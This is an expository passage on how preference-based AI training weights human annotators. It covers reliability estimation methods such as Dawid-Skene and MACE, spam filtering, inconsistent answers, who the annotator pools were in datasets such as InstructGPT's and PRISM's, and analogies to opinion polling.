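Sharing an interest with others can matter far more than being easy to read. In one shared decision, a member's expected benefit is proportional to the group's reliability times its size, because each member's signal also provides evidence about what the others want. Each of fifty hard-to-read people with a common interest would expect about 60 times the benefit of one easy-to-read person with r = 0.8 whose tastes are unrelated to anyone else's. Most of that difference comes from the group's size, since the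 ratio would still be 50 to 1 if the learner could read everyone perfectly.

Barberà and Jackson (2006) found a similar pattern in *On the Weights of Nations*, which studies how much each country's vote should count in a union such as the European Union. To maximize total welfare, each country's vote should be weighted by the net support it reveals, meaning the number of citizens who agree with it minus the number who disagree. When citizens' opinions are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the best weight for a large country grows only with the square root of its population. When each country consists of the same number of like-minded blocs, the best weights are proportional to population. Barberà and Jackson acknowledge that maximizing total welfare can serve citizens of different countries very unequally.

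A value learner also has to identify which users have similar preferences. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a system that clusters users by their inferred preferences, then uses a cluster's typical preferences to fill in for members who have given little feedback. But users whose feedback reveals less are harder to place in the right cluster.

Grouping also cannot recover tastes that people don't share. Suppose half the variation in preferences comes from large groups, whose shared tastes the learner estimates perfectly, and the other half is individual. A personal assistant would then give someone with r = 0.8 about 1.15 times the benefit it gives someone with r = 0.4, compared with 1.4 times without grouping, and the remaining gap would come entirely from the individual half.

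Averaging does not remove errors that a whole group shares, either. *Decision System Engineering* separates a bias that a person brings to every judgment from noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Asking the same person again reduces only the noise. Averaging across many people also reduces their personal biases, provided these are independent. But if the learner mistakes a group's habitual understatement for indifference, it makes the same error with each new member's answers. If such shared errors have half the variance of the preferences themselves, the group's reliability cannot exceed 0.67, however many people join.

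A shared error is harmless if the learner knows its size. Aigner and Cain observe that if a test marks one group down by a constant amount, an employer can add the points back. A learner can make the same correction only if someone has measured the error by comparing the learner's readings with what members of the group actually want.

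## How quality control treats inconsistent and dissenting annotators

The learner in the previous section knew how reliable each person was, but developers usually have to estimate it. They pay many strangers to compare answers, some of whom click through without reading. There is often no list of correct answers to check the work against, so developers check annotators against one another. This works well when the questions have right answers. On matters of taste or value, it reduces the influence of people who disagree with the majority, including those who would give the same answer every time.

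### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It treats the right answers and the annotators' accuracy as two unknowns, and uses a guess at each to improve the other:

1. Guess the answer to every question, for instance by majority vote.
2. Score each annotator by how often they gave the guessed answer.
3. Guess the answers again, giving more weight to annotators with higher scores.
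4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The full version uses probabilities instead of firm guesses. It also tabulates how often each annotator gives each label for each true answer, which can reveal someone who habitually avoids choosing by calling everything a tie. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that every round improves the fit to the observed answers, but that the process may stop at a solution that is better than similar solutions but not the best overall.

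When annotators choose between two options, step 3 gives an annotator who is right with probability p the weight log(p/(1−p)). Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that these weights are the best possible if annotators err independently and the learner knows each p.

| Chance of being right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
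| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

Five annotators who are each right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 2.03, so a single annotator who is right 90% of the time outvotes all five. If the learner starts by treating both answers as equally likely, it gives the single annotator's answer only a 54% probability, and a sixth opponent with 60% accuracy would reverse the decision.

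These weights add to the disadvantage that pooling already creates. An annotator who is right 60% of the time adds a quarter as much to a pooled margin as one who is right 90% of the time. Weighting then makes each of the less accurate annotator's judgments count less than a fifth as much, so the gap grows from 4 to 1 to about 22 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the weight log(p/(1−p)) equals β·d, where β is the annotator's consistency and d is the difference in quality. If everyone is judging the same real difference, each annotator's weight is proportional to their consistency.

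Hovy and colleagues published a descendant of this method, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), in 2013. MACE assumes that on each question an annotator either gives the true answer or "spams", which means drawing an answer from personal habit, such as always clicking "no". An annotator's *competence* is the chance that they are not spamming. MACE gives less competent annotators less weight, but *What is the ground truth?* (2021), a study of sound labeling, points out that it doesn't discard anyone. *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds. Exploring Model Label Variation* (2023) cites evidence that MACE's labels are usually more useful than majority votes and that its competence scores closely track annotators' actual proficiency.

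### When being right means agreeing with the majority

Suppose ten annotators work for the cooking website. Half of their comparisons are about facts, and all ten pick the correct answer 90% of the time. The other half are about length. Seven annotators prefer short answers, three prefer long ones, and each follows their own taste 90% of the time. None of them is careless, and the three are as accurate and consistent as the seven.

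The majority vote nearly always favors the short answer, so the learner treats "short" as correct. Each of the seven then appears to be right about 90% of the time and gets a weight of 2.20. Each of the three appears to be right on 90% of the factual questions but only 10% of the questions about length, or 50% overall. This gives them a weight of 0, so they lose their influence over facts as well as length. MACE would also give them a competence of about zero, because someone guessing between two options would match the inferred answer half the time too.

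If three quarters of the questions were about length, the three annotators would appear to be right 30% of the time and their weight would be −0.85. The Dawid-Skene method would then count their votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

Consistency makes matters worse for a dissenter. According to *Towards Group Learning* (2022), a judge who is right with probability q estimates the skill of an expert who is right with probability p as q·p + (1−q)·(1−p). Measured against the three annotators' own tastes, the inferred answers about length act as a judge with q close to 0. An annotator who follows their own taste 90% of the time therefore scores 10% on those questions, while one who follows it only 60% of the time scores 40%. If the three were that inconsistent about length, they would look right 65% of the time overall and keep a weight of 0.62. Inconsistency would thus preserve some of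 their influence, although in a pooled estimate it reduces a person's influence.

According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), anonymous two-way choices cannot show whether a developer should remove disagreement as noise, preserve it by personalizing the system, or ask more questions. A forced choice may also hide that some people would have picked neither answer. The Dawid-Skene method records who gave each judgment, but uses that information to score everyone against a single answer.

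Checking annotators against one another also misses errors they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' judgments in the same direction. They have not yet tested this hypothesis, but if it is right, annotators who share the bias would look reliable and unaffected annotators would look unreliable.

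### Whom spam filters remove

To find out whom these methods penalize in practice, researchers need datasets that keep the spammers' answers and identify the spammers by other means. Only two of the 22 datasets considered in *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) qualified. One is DICES-350, in which 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale. Its creators classified 19 of the raters as spammers. The other is a survey in which 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, answered 16 questions about their working experiences on a seven-point scale. Its creators classified 40 of the workers as spammers.

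The researchers tested three ways of scoring annotators. The first was MACE's competence score. The second, CrowdTruth, multiplies an annotator's agreement with other individuals by their agreement with the combined answer, and penalizes disagreement less on items that divide everyone. The third averages Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two people, over all of an annotator's pairings. The researchers also assigned random scores for comparison. They then removed annotators from the lowest score upward, and tracked how well each filter separated spammers from honest annotators and how the remaining answers changed.

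A filter that removes nobody correctly classifies 85% of the DICES annotators and 81% of the survey workers, because most people are honest. On the survey, no filter did better. On DICES, MACE and kappa did better while they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and both were most accurate at 2–4%, which is at most five people in a pool with 19 spammers. CrowdTruth quickly did worse than removing nobody. As the filters removed more people, they increasingly removed honest annotators who disagreed with the rest. The remaining answers generally became less varied, and their average moved away from the honest annotators' average. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that removing under 5% of annotators works best.

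The filters fail partly because they are designed to detect the wrong behavior. Most of the real spammers' answers had the same statistical pattern as those of honest annotators. The few spammers who stood out were less random than honest people, often giving nearly the same answer throughout. When the researchers added artificial spammers who clicked at random, all three filters caught many of them. The researchers then tried artificial spammers who always gave the dataset's most common answer. CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets, since a person who always gives the most popular answer agrees with others fairly often. MACE caught every one of these spammers on DICES but failed on the survey, where the same answer was the most popular for most questions. A worker who picked that answer every time matched MACE's inferred truth perfectly and was rated more competent than the honest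 workers.

The study's evidence is limited to two datasets, and its spammer labels are judgments, some of which may be wrong. The study also used MACE to remove annotators, as some developers do, although its usual role is to weight them. It tested only filters that look at the answers. Fleisig and colleagues expect that records of time spent, or test questions with known answers, would help identify spammers without relying on whether they agree with other annotators.

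### Answers without a preference behind them

A developer can also check each annotator's consistency by asking the same question twice. Someone who consistently disagrees with the other annotators passes this test. Some people who fail it may never have had a preference to express, and there is a good case for giving their answers less weight.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) bases this case on research into surveys and decision-making. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people asked the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers. Researchers call an answer a *non-attitude* when the person has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Constructed preferences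 explain why people sometimes choose A over B when comparing them directly but give B the higher score when rating each separately.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system would be, from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In their main count, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. A check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs gave 55%, so the PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs they included.

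In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the person had rated exactly the same reply, from the same chatbot, to exactly the same message. The researchers sorted these by hand into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
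| Measurement artifact (confusion or inattention) | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The chatbot agrees with a statement condemning insurrection leaders | 63 and 85 |

They recommend excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes. If the person who scored the greeting really has no view about it, ignoring the scores does that person no harm and keeps the scores from diluting other people's judgments. Constructed preferences need more care because they contain some information. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a system can reasonably learn from. The remedy for measurement artifacts is a clearer task or better screening.

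The researchers sorted the inconsistencies by their own judgment of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, but their definition practically required this, so it is not independent evidence. People in PRISM also rated replies during conversations, so the same reply may have deserved different scores at different points. Because the researchers classified only inconsistent pairs, the 57% figure for non-attitudes does not show how common they are among all judgments. A learner that sees only the clicks would have even more trouble identifying non-attitudes, because a weak preference can look the same.

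PluriHarms examined seven pairs of similar requests. The researchers judged the two requests equivalent in three pairs, where 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, annotators as a group rated the first version 15 points more harmful than the second, so some may have seen a real difference. In the other four pairs, the researchers considered one request worse, and 7.9% of ratings clearly reversed that order.

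### Who loses weight when consistency counts

To study how inconsistency affects combined judgments, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an *inconsistency ratio* for each annotator on each theme, such as self-harm or privacy. The ratio is the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme divided by the variance expected if the same number of their ratings were drawn at random from all themes. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how the annotator rated.

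The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between the ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, though the paper's abstract presents them as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators. If the halves contributed equally, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by about half that gap.

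The paper also reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators, with a score of 50 dividing harmful from harmless. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 requests, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. The paper does not explain how these counts produce 18.6%.

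It is unclear whether the new verdicts are better, because the ratio compares ratings of *different* requests on one theme, not repeated ratings of the same request. An annotator who sees a large difference between a mild question about drugs and a dangerous one gets a higher ratio than someone who rates every drug question as dangerous. Some of the link between consistency and strictness could therefore come from how consistency is measured. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering on this basis produces a better reward model.

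Inconsistency is only weakly linked to personal traits, which counts against the worry that consistency weighting would always penalize particular social groups. The researchers modeled the inconsistency ratios of 97 PluriHarms annotators using race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion, psychological traits and several other characteristics. None was a significant predictor at the 5% level, although women had very slightly higher ratios. About half of the remaining variation was between themes, and only about a tenth was between annotators. An analysis of PRISM gave a similar result.

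A sample of 97 people could miss small effects, and the listed characteristics do not include first language or dialect. The result also concerns steadiness rather than agreement, so it doesn't rule out bias in filters like MACE, which could penalize any group whose views differ from the majority's. Even a filter based on steadiness could favor one side of an argument. In PluriHarms, it would have given more weight to people who consider more requests harmful, whatever their background.

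### Reliability weights inside training

In 2026, several groups built reliability weights into chatbot training. Most of their methods modify direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The methods differ mainly in what they check a judgment against.

Huang and colleagues check annotators' labels against one another. They run the Dawid-Skene method on the comparisons with three possible labels (A, B or a tie), drop every comparison whose inferred answer is a tie, and give the rest more weight when reliable annotators agree. With five equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote gets 0.64 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. Dropping ties has the larger effect. The share of comparisons treated as ties rose from 12% under simple averaging to 29% in MultiPref, a dataset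 with 227 annotators, and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2, another dataset. A dropped comparison doesn't move the chatbot toward either the majority's or the minority's preference, so the chatbot keeps whatever habit it already had.

The method assumes that "a latent true preference exists" for each comparison. Huang and colleagues describe this preference as a statistical summary of conflicting views, not the objectively correct answer, but the method still scores annotators by how closely they match it. In MultiPref, the lowest scores went mainly to people who had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone who appeared in the same position in the records as one person.

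Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, check each judgment against the model in training. Every comparison gets its own weight w. If the model thinks the annotator's choice had probability p of being the true preference, the method sets the chance of seeing that choice at

w·p + (1 − w)·(1 − p)

At w = 1, the method uses the judgment as given, at w = 0.5 it ignores the judgment, and at w = 0 it reverses it. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to people preferring the short answer, and an annotator picks the long one. Lowering w makes that choice fit the model's prediction better, while a penalty on low weights keeps the method from discounting every judgment the model didn't predict. The method relies on most comparisons being reliable.

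It is hard to tell whether a single click was an error. Luo and colleagues prove that if reversed and correct labels were equally common, even a method that knew the true values would misclassify a judgment with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), where d is the difference in value between the two answers and β is set to 1. For d = 1 this is 27%, the same as the chance that Ana clicks on the answer she likes less.

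The researchers tested the method on about 20,000 comparisons after randomly reversing 10–30% of them. As the share of reversed labels grew, ordinary DPO's win rate against a chatbot trained on the original labels fell from 46% to 35%, while the weighted version's stayed between 53% and 55%. The method flagged about 30% of the reversed judgments and 11–13% of the others, so at most half of the flagged judgments had been reversed. Random reversals also resemble careless clicking more than the judgments of a minority with a shared taste. In separate simulations where errors followed a pattern, the method still did better than the alternatives, but its estimates were less accurate than with random errors.

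Both papers measure success by how often an automated evaluation picks the chatbot's answers. Huang and colleagues report, for example, that their method raised one model's win rate on a set of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%. Results like this suggest that giving contested judgments less weight can improve answers on average, but they don't show whether the people who made those judgments liked the resulting chatbot less.

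A third approach checks judgments against a small set of trusted examples. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) calculate how giving each training comparison slightly more weight would change a reward model's performance on the trusted set, then adjust the weights and repeat. With about 155,000 comparisons from visitors to Arena, the chatbot-voting website, and a trusted set of science, mathematics and coding questions, this reduced the error measure on new questions of the same kind by 15%. The method doesn't directly use agreement between visitors, so a dissenting group's comparisons could gain weight if the trusted examples reflected its views, and even a majority's could lose weight if its preferences differed from those examples. This gives whoever assembles the trusted set a great deal of control.

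Reliability estimates can also affect which annotators are asked. Liu and colleagues describe methods that estimate a separate β for each annotator and choose the question and the annotator together, to learn as much as possible from each paid judgment. Annotators whose answers are predicted to be uninformative may receive fewer questions.

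## Who is asked and who answers

The methods described so far all start from a collection of judgments. Before a method can discount a person's judgment, a developer has to recruit that person, show them a choice they care about and get an answer. Each step leaves some people out, and the learner has no record of them.

### The first annotator pools

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, on the judgments of about 40 contractors. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling firm. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, 53% were Southeast Asian and 32% were white. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, and Americans 17%.

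OpenAI chose these contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers. Candidates and researchers both flagged sensitive text and ranked chatbot answers, and OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement. This screening resembles the filters in the previous section, but it happens before any data are collected, so nobody can check afterwards whose judgments it excluded. For the final evaluations, OpenAI gave the contractors detailed definitions of helpful, truthful and harmless answers, so they weren't judging only by their own tastes. A mostly Asian pool could therefore still teach a chatbot the priorities of a company in California. OpenAI's customers wrote about 80% of the prompts used for the reward model's training data.

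Other early pools were also small or unrepresentative. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports survey replies from 21 annotators, who tended to be white and American. Google's paper on an early chatbot, *LaMDA* (2022), reports that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among its crowdworkers. Of the 324 Americans Anthropic recruited to provoke its models into harmful behavior, 66% had a college degree, compared with 33% in the census figures that *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) cites.

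Headcounts also overstate how many people shaped the result. A minority of those 324 people produced the overwhelming majority of the data. For its main comparisons, Anthropic relied on about 30 regular workers, half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the Mechanical Turk half usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons, because they took on more work and their pay rewarded speed. A pooled estimate counts judgments rather than people, so someone who submits ten times as many as another worker has up to ten times the influence.

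### PRISM

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to ask a wider range of people and to keep track of who said what. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific in late 2023. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and values, and wrote a short "constitution" on how an AI system should behave. Participants then had up to six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community.

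Participants wrote their own opening messages and saw up to four replies, each from a different model. They rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The study collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models and linked every rating to the participant's profile.

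The PRISM researchers matched 300 participants in the United States and 300 in Britain to census figures for age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they set quotas to get similar numbers of people from each world region. The sample still leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. In *PLURAL* (2026), Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues point out that over 65% of participants are white and over 40% come from the two census-matched countries. Researchers continue to depend on PRISM. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, uses it because few other datasets have the necessary information about each person.

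Kirk and colleagues used the American and British samples to test whether it matters who is asked. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited everybody else. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that served the population badly. In the American sample, groups of 100 men also made worse choices for the whole population than mixed groups of 100.

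However, groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than mixed groups did, while leaving non-white people worse off. A plausible reason is that sampling only from the majority gives a less noisy measure of the majority's taste. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would see this as an improvement.

Unlike most studies of representation, this experiment measures benefit directly. But the groups chose among finished models, whereas real annotators supply data for training a new one. No choice would have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favorite when it appeared alongside others.

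### What the answers on offer leave out

Even a representative panel can fail to express its preferences if it isn't shown the answers its members would prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, annotators can choose the best of those, but the data won't show that some of them wanted one that drew on their faith.

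The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw replies that differed along two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Opinions varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English replies were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies to one prompt, the usual maximum in such comparisons, 60–80% of the sets contained no reply on the traditional side, or none on the security side.

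This limits what a learner can find out. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge choose among PRISM's replies by a fixed preference, such as for the more traditional one, and trained models on those choices. The models barely changed, even though the choices were consistent. When the researchers instead had a model write four replies representing diverse values, training on the judge's choices produced models that beat the originals in about 70–90% of comparisons. The same AI judge did the labeling and the scoring, so these figures show that the models could learn a preference, not that people liked the result.

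The team then used such varied replies to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM.

Agarwal and colleagues object that Community Alignment still covers only three non-Western countries, by their count. Their own dataset, PLURAL, starts from a survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries. They selected 2,000 respondents from 20 of those countries and used language models to turn each respondent's survey answers into invented dilemmas, each with one reply the person would supposedly like and one they would not. The respondents never saw any of the roughly 500,000 resulting comparisons, so each person's influence depends on how well a language model guesses, from a few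 survey answers, what they would prefer in a situation they were never asked about.

The synthetic comparisons clearly keep some of the information in the original answers. A statistical model choosing among five countries identified a respondent's country 78% of the time from the synthetic comparisons and 89% from the original answers. Agarwal and colleagues also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan whether the resulting chatbots reflected values common in their country. They couldn't ask people in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few participants there.

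### What developers and researchers disclose

It has become harder to find out who trains commercial chatbots. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed three years of public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The documents generally describe what annotators did, such as comparing two answers. They give few details about how the companies chose and trained annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might have affected their judgments, and the more recent documents reveal less than the older ones.

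Developers have also replaced some annotators with AI judges. The developers describe the behavior they want, and a model produces or rates answers to match. Its judgments can be very consistent, but they don't add anyone new's preferences, because they come from the written principles and the data used to train the model. Hired workers still make some of the judgments, as Anthropic's September 2026 system card shows, but their share is unknown.

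Academic papers have similar gaps. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. For about 90% of tasks, the papers said what kind of people did the work, such as crowdworkers or students. They reported annotators' language proficiency for only 24%. Most personal characteristics were rarer still:

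| Detail reported about annotators | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The researchers used a lenient standard for education, counting it as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts. They also selected papers that mentioned human annotation in the title or abstract, which may make reporting look better than it is. Annotators' age and politics don't matter for every task, but papers on subjective topics such as hate speech and humor were not systematically better documented overall. Without these details, nobody can tell whether the majority of a dataset's annotators resembles the majority of the people a system will serve.

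### Whose opinions reward models match

Researchers can also test a finished reward model to infer whose opinions it reflects. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven public reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer, and a formula converted the scores into percentages, treated as the share of a population choosing each answer. Elle then measured how closely these percentages matched the answers of 60 demographic groups.

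The models came closest to Southerners and people with less formal education, although one might expect models that favor articulate and well-represented people to match affluent graduates best. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked well, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked badly. The order was largely similar across models. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.67 across all groups, 0.91 among income groups, and only 0.42 among education groups.

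This result may partly reflect how the percentages are calculated. Suppose 80% of one group and 55% of another answer "yes" to a question. If a reward model scores "yes" 1.39 points above "no", the calculation converts that gap to 80%, which matches the first group. A second model with a gap of 0.2 points gets 55%, which matches the second group. Both models prefer the same answer, and training a chatbot hard on either would push it toward "yes". A model with weak preferences about survey questions will therefore resemble whichever groups are most evenly split. A group can be evenly split because its members disagree or because many of them answer at random. Elle's study does not separate these explanations.

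The study measures how closely reward models match different groups, not how much those groups influenced them. It doesn't trace the models' scores to particular annotators, and a reward model can match a group that supplied none of its data. Most of the results date from 2024 and concern models that are now old. Elle found that telling a reward model which group to represent made little difference, so developers cannot count on a simple instruction to correct a poor match.

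Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, looked for unequal scores instead. Their "demographic groups" are academics in eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science. They collected 2,000 real paper titles and abstracts from each field and had eight reward models score each abstract as a reply to a request for an abstract with that title. They reasoned that because experts wrote all the abstracts, a fair model should give every field the same average score. But in every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different averages.

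A gap of this kind has no direct effect on standard chatbot training, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the *same* request. If a reward model gave every physics abstract five extra points, the points would cancel, and its predicted choices and the chatbot trained on it would stay the same. The gap could matter if a developer used one cutoff for all subjects, for instance by keeping only answers that score above 10. The model may also judge some fields less accurately, but average scores can't show that.

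The size of the gaps is also hard to interpret. Song and colleagues divide the largest gap between fields by the model's overall average score, which gives values from about 10% to 263%. But reward scores have no natural zero, so adding the same number to every score would change these percentages without changing the model's behavior.

### Informed minorities in opinion polls

Survey researchers studied unequal answers long before chatbots existed. In *The Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1992) argued that random errors in opinion polls cancel out, an effect known as the miracle of aggregation, leaving public opinion as a whole stable and sensible.

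The political scientist Scott Althaus disagreed about what remains after random answers cancel out. In *Opinion Polls, Information Effects, and Political Equality* (1996), he argued that people who know little about politics lose influence over poll results because they more often give no opinion and answer more randomly when they do give one. The totals then mostly reflect the views of better-informed people, who tend to be richer and more educated.

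An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Of 100 people, 60 are poorly informed, and 65% of them would support a welfare program if they thought it over. The other 40 are well informed, and 35% of them support it. True support is therefore 53%.

| What happens in the poll | In favor | Against | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives a considered answer | 53 | 47 | 53% |
| 20 poorly informed people say "don't know" | 40 | 40 | 50% |
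| 20 of the remaining 40 also answer at random | 37 | 43 | 46% |

The random answers do cancel here, with 10 on each side, but they replace considered answers that would have favored the program 13 to 7. The poorly informed group's lead for the program falls from 18 votes to 6, while the well informed group keeps its full lead of 12 against it.

Page and Shapiro could still be right that such a poll is stable. If the same share of people stay silent or guess every year, the result will be close to 46% every year. Random errors also don't shift the average when people report a position on an open-ended scale, such as how many dollars to spend. But in a yes-or-no question, they pull the result toward an even split, as they do in a pooled reward model.

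Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, estimated the size of the effect in real polls using American election surveys that also tested political knowledge. He modeled how opinions varied with knowledge among people of similar age, income, education and other traits. He then predicted what each person would say with the highest knowledge score, and added up the predictions. Simulated opinion often differed from the actual results by several percentage points, and on some questions the majority changed sides. Simulated opinion was more liberal on some social issues but more skeptical of government intervention in others.

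These estimates assume that knowledge itself causes the difference. People who follow politics closely may differ from others in ways the surveys didn't measure, so learning more might not lead the others to the same views. A simulation of informed opinion also doesn't show what people currently want.

### When silence leans one way

Polls misrepresent public opinion when the people who say "don't know" have a different mix of leanings from everyone else. Adam Berinsky, another political scientist, calls this *exclusion bias*. In *Silent Voices* (2004), he argues that Americans with less money and education would gain from welfare programs but find it harder to turn that interest into an answer to a survey question. They say "don't know" more often, so polls understate support for the programs.

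The bias can also be in the opposite direction. In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (1999), Berinsky examined poll questions about racially integrating schools. Some opponents who could have stated their opinion clearly apparently said "don't know" to avoid seeming racist, so polls overstated support for integration.

Berinsky estimated the missing opinions with two linked equations, one for whether a person answers and one for what they say. The method depends on assumptions about people whose views nobody observed. He had a rare chance to check it against the 1989 New York mayoral election, which David Dinkins, a Black candidate, won by far less than polls had predicted. When Berinsky estimated how undecided voters leaned, the forecast came closer to the result.

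Many more people say "don't know" when the interviewer offers it as an answer. Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, randomly offered that option to some respondents and not to others. Offering it often lowered the share answering "for" or "against" by around 20 percentage points. On an obscure farm trade bill, about three in ten people gave an opinion without the option and about one in ten did with it. The balance between "for" and "against" usually changed little among those who still gave an opinion, which suggests that exclusion bias is a problem only on particular subjects.

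### Forced choices in chatbot training

Many comparisons in RLHF have no "don't know" option. OpenAI's evaluation instructions for InstructGPT allowed ties in some difficult cases, but training a standard reward model requires a winner and a loser. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, notes that some annotators have no preference between two answers.

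Forcing people to answer recovers some information from those with a weak or unspoken leaning, but only adds noise from those with none. In the example above, suppose the 20 people who said "don't know" had to choose. If they flipped coins, support would be 47 out of 100, and the program would still lose by 6 votes. If they chose as they would have after some thought, support would rise to 50 out of 100.

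The comparison with polls is weaker in other respects. People answering a survey on welfare policy may lack the knowledge it requires, whereas annotators have both answers in front of them. Developers also pay and screen annotators, so many people who would have said "don't know" never join the pool. Althaus's argument also depends on random answers being more common in some social groups than in others. The research on PRISM and PluriHarms in the previous section found almost no such pattern for inconsistency, although it sampled only people who had already signed up.

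The analogy fits voluntary feedback better. A chatbot user who never clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is like a respondent who declines to answer, and a developer who trains on the clicks has to assume the silent users want the same things as those who click. Berinsky's work gives reason to doubt that assumption when the subject is embarrassing or hard to put into words.

### Stakeholders who cannot answer

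Some stakeholders could not answer under any survey design. Infants, animals, people not yet born and some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot compare two chatbot replies, though decisions made with AI may affect them. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that designers who want an AI system to follow society's views must first decide whose views count. They can't leave this to a vote, because they would first have to decide who may vote.

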